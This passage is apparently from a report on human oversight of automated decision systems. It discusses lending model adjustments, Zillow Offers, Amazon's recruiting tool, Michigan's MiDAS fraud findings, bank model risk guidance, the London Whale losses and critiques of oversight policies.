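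False refusals fall by 475 a month and missed defaults rise by 75, so the lender gains only if a missed default costs less than about 6.3 times the profit on a good loan. If it costs four times that profit, the lender gains the profit on 175 good loans a month, but if it costs ten times, the lender loses the profit on 275. This calculation leaves out the benefit to the 475 people who now get loans and the harm to the 75 who take on debts they can't repay.

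A new threshold is quick to introduce and easy to reverse, but it doesn't change how the model ranks people. If the model ranks a good borrower near the bottom because of somebody else's debt, the lender will still refuse them. The lender also has to repeat any bias audit at the new threshold.

### Correcting data and recalibrating

Correcting one person's record rarely harms anyone else. Correcting an error in everyone's records is riskier if the model was trained on the faulty data. For example, if every card balance in the training data was a tenth too low, accurate balances would be about 11% higher than those the model learned from. After the correction, applicants would look riskier even though none had borrowed more. The lender would have to retrain the model when it corrected the data.

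Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but usually doesn't change the ranking. It suits a case like the LendingClub loans described earlier, where a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a true risk of about 15%. After recalibrating, a lender that refused everyone above 15% would start to refuse people it had previously scored at just over 10%. That is sensible if the higher risk lasts. But a lender learns about defaults late, so it may tighten its lending in response to a recession that has already ended.

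### Retraining on overrides

If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, the lender may need to retrain the model on newer cases. Retraining can fix errors that a single adjustment can't, but it can also make the model wrong about cases it used to predict correctly.

An override records a reviewer's judgment, which may be wrong. Overrides are still tempting as training data because they are available immediately, while repayment records take a year or more. Suppose 400 flagged loan applicants would all repay, and half of them have degrees. If reviewers clear 120 of the 200 graduates but only 60 of the 200 others, a model that treats these decisions as correct will learn that a degree lowers the risk of default, although it made no difference in this group.

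The retrained model will then flag fewer graduates, so reviewers will overrule it less often, and the lender may take the drop in overrides as proof that the model has improved. Removing degrees from the data may not help, because a person's job or postcode can reveal much the same information. The Danish job portal's recommender may have acquired its bias from recruiters' earlier choices in a similar way.

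A lender can use reviewers' overrides to find errors in its data. If reviewers keep clearing people whose payslips show more income than their files do, the lender has found a data error that it can fix at the source. When reviewers approve applicants the model flagged, the lender can also train the model on whether those applicants repaid. It can't do this when a reviewer refuses someone the model would have accepted, because it never learns whether that person would have repaid.

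### Running the old and new versions together

Before the lender switches to a new version, it can run both on the same applications while only the old one affects decisions. In the threshold example, the two versions would produce different results for 550 applications a month. Staff can read some of these files to see whether the change helps the people it was meant to help. If the lender has retrained the model, staff should also look for applicants who were accepted under the old version but would be refused under the new one.

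This comparison can't show whether the 550 applicants would repay, because the lender is still refusing them. To find out, the lender can use the new version for a randomly chosen tenth of applications, which would add about 55 loans a month. After six months it would have 330 such loans and could expect about 45 defaults, or 13.6%. That result would put the true default rate between roughly 10% and 17%. If a default costs four times the profit on a good loan, these loans are profitable overall as long as fewer than 20% default, so the test would support the change. The lender would still have to wait for the loans to mature, but a mistake would affect only a tenth of its applicants.

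### Manual adjustment and withdrawal at Zillow

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. To set its offers, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, and it aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. During 2021 its margin went from a gain of 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth. On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose at least another $240 million.

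Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on an earnings call that the company could have blamed unusual events, adjusted its models and carried on. He thought it would be naive to assume such events wouldn't happen again, and that the business needed to grow much larger to make steady profits. Withdrawing a model makes sense when a deployer can't reduce its errors to a level it can tolerate. It also ends any benefit the model provided, which in this case was a quick sale for homeowners who wanted one.

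Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers as well as its model. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their allegation that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors. Purchases then more than doubled in one quarter. A 7% increase adds $28,000 to the offer on a $400,000 home, while a margin of two percentage points is $8,000. The ruling let the investors sue as a group but did not decide whether the allegation was true.

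If Zillow's staff adjusted the model's outputs by hand, the model may be less to blame than Zillow said. A deployer that makes such adjustments should keep the original figure beside the adjusted one, or it won't be able to tell later which was wrong. An adjustment can be a useful temporary fix when staff know something the model doesn't, such as a new tax that starts next month. It becomes dangerous when it is really made to meet a sales target, or when nobody removes it after the reason for it has passed.

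Zillow could see the fault within months because it had to resell the homes. Its shareholders waited much longer for a remedy. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that Zillow denied fraud and said it had disclosed the risks. In October 2026, weeks after the Supreme Court declined its appeal, the company agreed to pay $212.5 million, according to Corso (2026), in *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*. The lawsuit was about losses on shares, so employees who lost their jobs get nothing from it. Homeowners whom Zillow overpaid had no loss to recover.

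### Amazon's recruiting tool

The main account of Amazon's abandoned recruiting model is a Reuters report from October 2018, which relied on people who knew the project. Amazon began building the model in 2014 to rate job applicants, and trained it on CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, staff had noticed that the model marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

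Amazon edited the model to ignore those terms but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't disadvantage women in other ways. The problem was the model's target, because a model trained to pick people who resemble past recruits will use any available sign of that resemblance, including those left after some terms are removed. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Amazon's own staff found this fault, apparently within about a year. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. If the sources are right, some women may have missed an interview because of the fault. There seems to be no public record of Amazon going back over those applications.

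### Finding the people affected

To reopen past decisions, a deployer has to identify the people affected, decide their cases again and undo the consequences. If the lender in the example had used its old threshold for a year, 6,600 of the people it refused would pass under the new one, and 5,700 of them would repay. The lender can find all 6,600 only if it kept their data and scores. It can then invite them to apply again, but a new loan won't recover the extra interest some of them have paid to other lenders.

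The lender's duty to the people it refused also depends on why it would now accept them. If it has changed its threshold, that is a change of policy, and it intended the earlier refusals. If its own form deleted applicants' incomes, it refused people it had meant to accept, and they have a much stronger claim to a remedy.

A deployer that waits for people to appeal will miss most of those affected by its errors. Michigan's unemployment agency learned how many it had missed when it reviewed the fraud findings made with its computer system, MiDAS.

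### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS matched records and followed fixed rules instead of estimating probabilities. MiDAS began operating in October 2013, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. If an employer reported only a worker's total wages for a quarter, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks they claimed benefits.

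The software then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had little reason to check after their benefits ended. If the person didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, the software recorded a finding of intentional fraud. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, and the agency could take it from tax refunds and wages. Automation removed a human check on these findings. One contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they thought too harsh on claimants.

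People outside the agency exposed the fault. Claimants sued in April 2015, and in July the state's auditor criticised the handling of undelivered mail. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August, 22 months after they began. In November the US Department of Labor found that the agency had broken federal law, in part because no staff member had assessed whether claimants intended to deceive.

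### What the reviews found

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of some of the cases found 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the complete results, in which a smaller share were wrong.

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
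|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings, all in cases where the person had not appealed. Only 4,955 other cases, or 7% of the total, had gone through an appeal, so a remedy that depended on appeals would have left tens of thousands of unsupported findings in place.

A reversal didn't always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said most people whose findings were reversed had received too much but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding based only on a failure to reply. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), they reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. The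 70% is therefore the share of findings the state couldn't support. It should have checked those findings before it took anyone's money.

The lower reversal rate for investigators' cases suggests that people caught some mistakes, though those cases may have been stronger to begin with. Staff could follow the same rules as the software, so their involvement didn't guarantee an independent judgement. The agency estimated that only about 15% of all findings might have been fully automatic, far fewer than the 40,195 it described as resolved by computer. The figures probably differ because they used different standards for how much a person had to do to count as involved.

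Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to lasting changes in a legal settlement, which it describes in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Trained staff review every potential fraud case, and notices go by post as well as email. Employers' records must show the week in which a person earned their wages. The agency waits for the result of any appeal before collecting money.

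### Who got their money back

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money.

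Others waited for the review. Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million by February 2019, but about 500 people had still not claimed what they were owed, and the state asked the public to help find them (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

A refund returns only the money the agency took. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt and still fail credit checks. Bauserman and others sued for these further losses in 2015, and the state agreed to pay $20 million in 2022. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) quotes the judge congratulating the lawyers on a "100 percent settlement or better" for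 the people they were able to represent.

Those people were about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 whom the agency had wrongly accused. Claimants had to sue within six months of losing their money, so the state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). Anyone who lost wages or a tax refund in 2014 was too late, although the agency didn't stop the automatic findings until August 2015 and took two more years to finish its review.

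Claimants also tried to hold individual officials responsible. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were not personally liable to the four claimants left in that case. The court's reason was that no earlier decision had clearly established that notices and appeals like these were inadequate (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*).

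## Who has the power and the incentive to intervene

The people MiDAS wrongly accused had strong reason to stop it but no power to do so, while the officials who could have switched it off had much less to lose if it kept running. Banks have done the most to give one group of people both the power to stop a model and a reason to use that power. A large bank employs staff to look for faults in its models, and they can prevent colleagues from using a bad one.

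### How a bank challenges its own models

Much of this arrangement goes back to April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The agencies asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, listing each model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, and the people responsible for it. If a supplier of credit data makes a mistake, the bank can then look up which models use those data.

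Suppose the lender in the running example builds a new model to predict defaults. The lending department owns the model and is responsible for how staff use it. Before anyone uses it, validators who neither built it nor work with it examine its design and data, try extreme inputs and compare it with alternatives. If they find a serious fault, the lender should either not use the model or use it only under tight limits until someone fixes it. The validators then review it at least once a year. Internal auditors check whether the validators did their work on time, whether anyone broke a restriction, and whether the validators had enough standing to object, but they don't repeat the validators' tests.

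Supervisors call this kind of criticism effective challenge, and in 2011 they said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. They doubted that a model's users could provide it alone. A lending manager may complain about a model that loses her business, but she is less likely to question one that makes her results look good. The OCC therefore wanted validators to have no stake in the outcome, and suggested tying their pay to the quality of their criticism. It also suggested judging validators' influence by looking for cases in which the bank had changed a model because of their findings. Such cases are better evidence of influence than an organisation chart, though a bank with very good models would have few of them.

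### The 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 21-page text with a 12-page one, SR 26-2. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by Orrick, a law firm that advises banks, compares the two.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets (a limit added later) | Banks with more than $30 billion |
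| Effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Quality of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Overrides | Bank tracks them and analyses their results | No specific advice |
| Simple rule-based software | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |
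| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |

The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their general risk management to control generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. It also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

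Supervisors now state that they won't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, but in a footnote they retain the power to act against illegal or unsafe practices. The change is smaller than it looks, because a 2021 rule already barred them from treating guidance as law.

The main argument for the new text is that examiners had applied the old one too rigidly. Orrick reports this complaint, especially about small banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year. A full annual check of a harmless model takes time that validators could spend on a dangerous one. Banks also differ so much that a fixed structure may suit few of them, and even in 2011 supervisors wrote that independence was "not an end in itself".

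The argument against the new guidance is that it weakens validators' bargaining position. Under the old guidance, a validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could tell the model's owner that examiners expected the problem to be fixed first. Now the owner can reply that the guidance isn't binding, and the validator has to persuade senior managers that the model is unsafe. Some banks will still give their validators enough support, but these banks needed the guidance least.

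Neither text was written mainly to protect borrowers. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the chance of adverse financial consequences, and a bank may oversee a model lightly if it matters little to the business. A small-loans model that wrongly refuses hundreds of people a month might qualify for this lighter oversight. The guidance also excludes rule-based software, so it might not cover a bank that used software like MiDAS to accuse customers of fraud.

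### The London Whale

Nine months after supervisors issued SR 11-7, effective challenge failed at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In 2012 these positions, the work of a trader nicknamed the London Whale, lost about $6.2 billion.

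That January, the office exceeded its limit for value-at-risk, the measure of trading losses described in the section on monitoring. It had been developing a new model that gave lower figures, and the bank's separate Model Review Group approved the model at the end of the month. According to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the office's reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put the traders back within their limit although they had not sold anything.

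JPMorgan's own task force, which also reported in 2013, found that staff had run the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the change should have been 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have shown 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The mistake halved the measured changes, so the positions looked much safer than they were.

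The reviewers noticed some of the model's practical weaknesses and asked for repairs, but they approved it before anyone had made them. The task force found some evidence that they hurried because the investment office was pressing them. Although the reviewers were formally independent, they didn't make a powerful office wait. People in that office had little reason to question a model that had just solved the office's problem with the limit. The bank had plenty of other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits between January and April.

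Both sides of the argument about SR 26-2 can cite this case. JPMorgan had separated its reviewers from its traders but still made the mistake, which supports the view that structure matters less than the quality of a review. But the 2011 guidance warned that spreadsheets were prone to error and told banks to restrict their use of seriously deficient models until they had fixed them. Following that advice would probably have prevented the mistake, and the new guidance has much less detail of this kind.

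### Paying loan officers by volume

JPMorgan's reviewers came under pressure from another department. A lender's pay scheme can create similar pressure, as one did at a large American bank in 2005. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied more than 30,000 small-business loan applications handled by over 130 of the bank's officers.

All the officers had earned a fixed salary. To encourage officers to find new customers, the bank cut the salary of about half of them to 80% of its old level and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. The other officers kept their old pay.

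Compared with officers on fixed pay, those with the bonus made 31% more loans, their loans were 15% larger, and their default rate was 24% higher. If officers on fixed pay made 100 loans and five defaulted, officers with the bonus would make 131 and about eight would default. The bank didn't necessarily lose money, because the extra loans also earned interest. But the scheme was meant to get officers to bring in more applications or better ones, and they hadn't done so.

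The new borrowers looked as safe on paper as the old ones. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had stopped acting on unfavourable information from interviews and other contact with applicants. Human reviewers are useful because they have this private information, but the bonus gave the officers a reason to ignore it.

Credit scores also stopped predicting defaults among loans from officers with the bonus, though they still did so among loans from officers on fixed pay. A more elaborate default model failed in the same way, mainly for loans larger than those in the data used to build it. A lender monitoring borrowers' characteristics would have noticed nothing wrong until the loans went bad, although it could have spotted the problem earlier from the rise in loan sizes.

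The bank's officers lost their bonus if later checks found fault with more than 5% of their approvals. A committee that included the branch manager made each decision, and the manager's career depended on how the loans performed. Risk staff watched for departures from the bank's rules. These safeguards probably failed because the officer had conducted the interview, so the others could easily check the documents but not what she had left out.

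The bank assigned officers to the bonus according to which of two personnel computer systems, left over from a merger, held their records. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had similar applications and loans in the previous year, so the comparison is still fairly convincing. Agarwal and Ben-David also cite an experiment at an Indian bank by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in which officers rewarded for volume approved more loans of lower quality.

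An employer could hold back part of loan officers' bonuses until the loans had been outstanding for a year or two. Officers would then care about repayment, but they could also refuse too many applicants, because turning away a good borrower would never count against them.

### Authority that staff don't use

Advisers at the Polish job centres mentioned earlier had the opposite problem, because they had little to gain by intervening. The system assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Advisers changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

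The system's accuracy could explain this only if it was almost perfect. If it got 100 profiles in 1,000 wrong, advisers who changed only ten profiles would have left at least 90 errors in place. The override rate may slightly understate advisers' influence, since an adviser who disagreed with the result she expected could have altered the answers she typed in.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that staff may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to be right. An adviser who accepts a wrong profile can say she followed the procedure, while one who wrongly changes a profile has to defend her own judgement. If a mistaken override would cause her nine times as much trouble as a mistake she let through, then to protect herself she should overrule the system only when she is at least 90% sure it is wrong. In signal detection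 terms, the employer has raised her response threshold without changing her ability to spot errors. American election clerks who fear prosecution have a similar reason to accept a flag.

People can also have the knowledge and motive to intervene but lack the authority. The EDPS describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to adjust grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change it. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.

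### How German lenders use discretion

Staff at German banks seem more willing to depart from a system's advice. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 experts on consumer loans of up to about €1 million, ten of whom worked for lenders. A bank's software typically gives each application a green, yellow or red light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means she should refuse it. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software.

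The yellow light saves time by directing analysts to cases where the software's confidence is low, but it can't catch cases where the software is wrong with high confidence. One adviser described a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment was more than enough to live on until then, but the software registered only that he had no income. A person had to notice the problem and take the application out of the automated process. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and argue that banks should deliberately allow for it.

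This discretion can also hurt applicants. An adviser described colleagues who refused a business because another customer in the same industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher reported that some banks would turn down a loan that looked good if an employee had a bad feeling about it. The study did not compare these decisions with later defaults, so it can't show whether the exceptions helped overall.

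Züger and colleagues list several influences on whether staff intervene. An officer whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one paid by volume. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may be less willing to depart from a recommendation. Some employees also called the software AI and overestimated its abilities, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An adviser who thinks a machine has learned from millions of loans may accept a refusal she would question if she knew her own managers had written the rule behind it.

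The researchers suggest that each bank appoint someone to oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved. They also worry about online applications, where customers enter their own data and have no adviser to notice when their situation doesn't fit the form.

### What an overseer needs

The four conditions for oversight proposed by Sterz, Baum and colleagues, introduced earlier, are power to intervene, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Apart from self-control, they closely match the influence, competence and incentives in SR 11-7, although Sterz and colleagues are philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists who were writing about AI in general. Self-control is a useful addition because an exhausted reviewer may meet the other three conditions and still miss an obvious error.

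These conditions explain the cases fairly well. The loan officers with a bonus had power and knowledge but the wrong intentions, as did the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who put their company's interests first. The Polish advisers had formal power, but heavy workloads and fear of criticism discouraged them from using it. The conditions are less useful for deciding what to change. A deployer can't observe an employee's intentions, though it can check how her bonus is calculated. An overseer can also meet all four conditions and still make decisions worse, because a well-informed and well-meaning person may be less accurate than the model.

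Gaube and colleagues look beyond the individual overseer to three layers of oversight. In lending, real-time oversight would be an underwriter stopping a mistaken refusal. Systemic oversight would be an analyst noticing that refusals had risen across all branches and having the model retrained. Compliance oversight would be an officer ordering changes because the lender was breaking the law or a contract. This division helps an organisation see which kind of oversight it lacks. Michigan, for instance, lacked real-time oversight because it had removed the staff who would have checked each fraud accusation, and a later audit could not have prevented the first wrong accusation.

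The layers also depend on one another. An analyst who studies overrides to find faults will learn nothing if reviewers are afraid to override the model. At JPMorgan, the reviewers and risk staff relied on senior managers who could have enforced the investment office's limits. Gaube and colleagues offer the framework as a foundation for research, and nobody has yet tested whether organisations that adopt it catch more errors.

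Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he borrows remedies from democratic government, which doesn't rely on rulers being good. He proposes that overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and have limited powers. Their work should also be open to court review and visible to the public. Laux thinks the EU's AI Act pays attention to overseers' competence but gives little guidance on making oversight effective, even though Article 14 requires companies to design for it.

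His approach suits the incentive problem better than more training would. But the bank in the bonus experiment already made decisions collectively and checked them later, and this didn't prevent the rise in defaults. Distrust works only if the person checking has her own source of information. For example, the bank could have had somebody else telephone a random sample of applicants before approval and compared their answers with the information already recorded.

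### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, people may blame the overseer for something she couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the people who chose it.

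*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The technology companies blamed the investigators, and the police chief said that the technology hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so an officer who arrested everyone it matched would arrest 24 innocent people for each correct match.

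The detective still deserved some blame, as Green accepts, because he could have investigated further before making an arrest. Senior staff are sometimes blamed too. After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan paid about $920 million in penalties, the head of the investment office left, and the board halved the chief executive's pay. But in Michigan, an appeals court found that two supervisors weren't personally liable.

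Elish's idea is most useful before an accident, for asking whether a person could prevent the harm with the time, information and authority she has. An underwriter who gets 30 seconds for each file could not, and the manager who set that pace should answer for the mistakes she misses.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks many laws on human oversight make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect. People accept bad recommendations and reject good ones, and their decisions often don't improve when they see an explanation.

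Green's larger objection is that promising human oversight helps agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. He discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending as long as they used their own discretion. The court approved Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and must be good enough to justify its influence if it does. If an agency trusts a tool only because staff will often overrule it, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. The OCC gave banks similar advice in 2011, writing that frequent overrides often show that a model needs revision.

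Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first explain why the decision suits an algorithm and show that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would then test whether they can do so effectively, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the work. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

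To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 78% correct decisions, an agency would need to test about 3,100 decisions made with the tool and as many made without it. It would need more if each person made many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A national agency could run a test this large, but a small town would find it hard.

Green's reading of the evidence may be too pessimistic, at least outside government. Suppliers who could adjust their recommended credit lines had fewer late payments, and Danish recruiters produced more balanced lists than the software did. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overruled many of an algorithm's errors. These results count against assuming that people always fail, but they don't refute his proposal, because they came from testing particular people with particular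 tools.

Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve people. According to Züger and colleagues, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors identify nine roles for a person in an automated process. These include protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down, and helping people use the system. A refused applicant may reasonably want someone to hear her explanation even if the decision stays the same. But an agency that involves people for reasons like these should say so, and shouldn't also promise that they will catch the algorithm's mistakes.

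Green's critique also covers only part of human oversight. He defines the term as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a prediction, which leaves out validators, auditors and most of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. His own remedy is a form of systemic oversight, and banks could adopt part of it without waiting for a law. Their validators usually test a model alone, but they could also have loan officers judge a sample of old applications with and without the model, then compare those decisions with whether the borrowers repaid.

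Green's preference for human decisions until an agency proves otherwise is harder to defend. Unaided officials also make biased and inaccurate decisions, and they don't have to pass a test first. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. It would be fairer to test the existing process alongside the proposed one and require the agency to publish both results.

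Public approval is a weak safeguard when a tool's mistakes affect a small group. An elected president ordered the expansion of SAVE, and elected officials in many states chose to use it. Most of their voters were born citizens and were unlikely to be wrongly flagged, so they had little reason to object on behalf of naturalised citizens, who were at greater risk.
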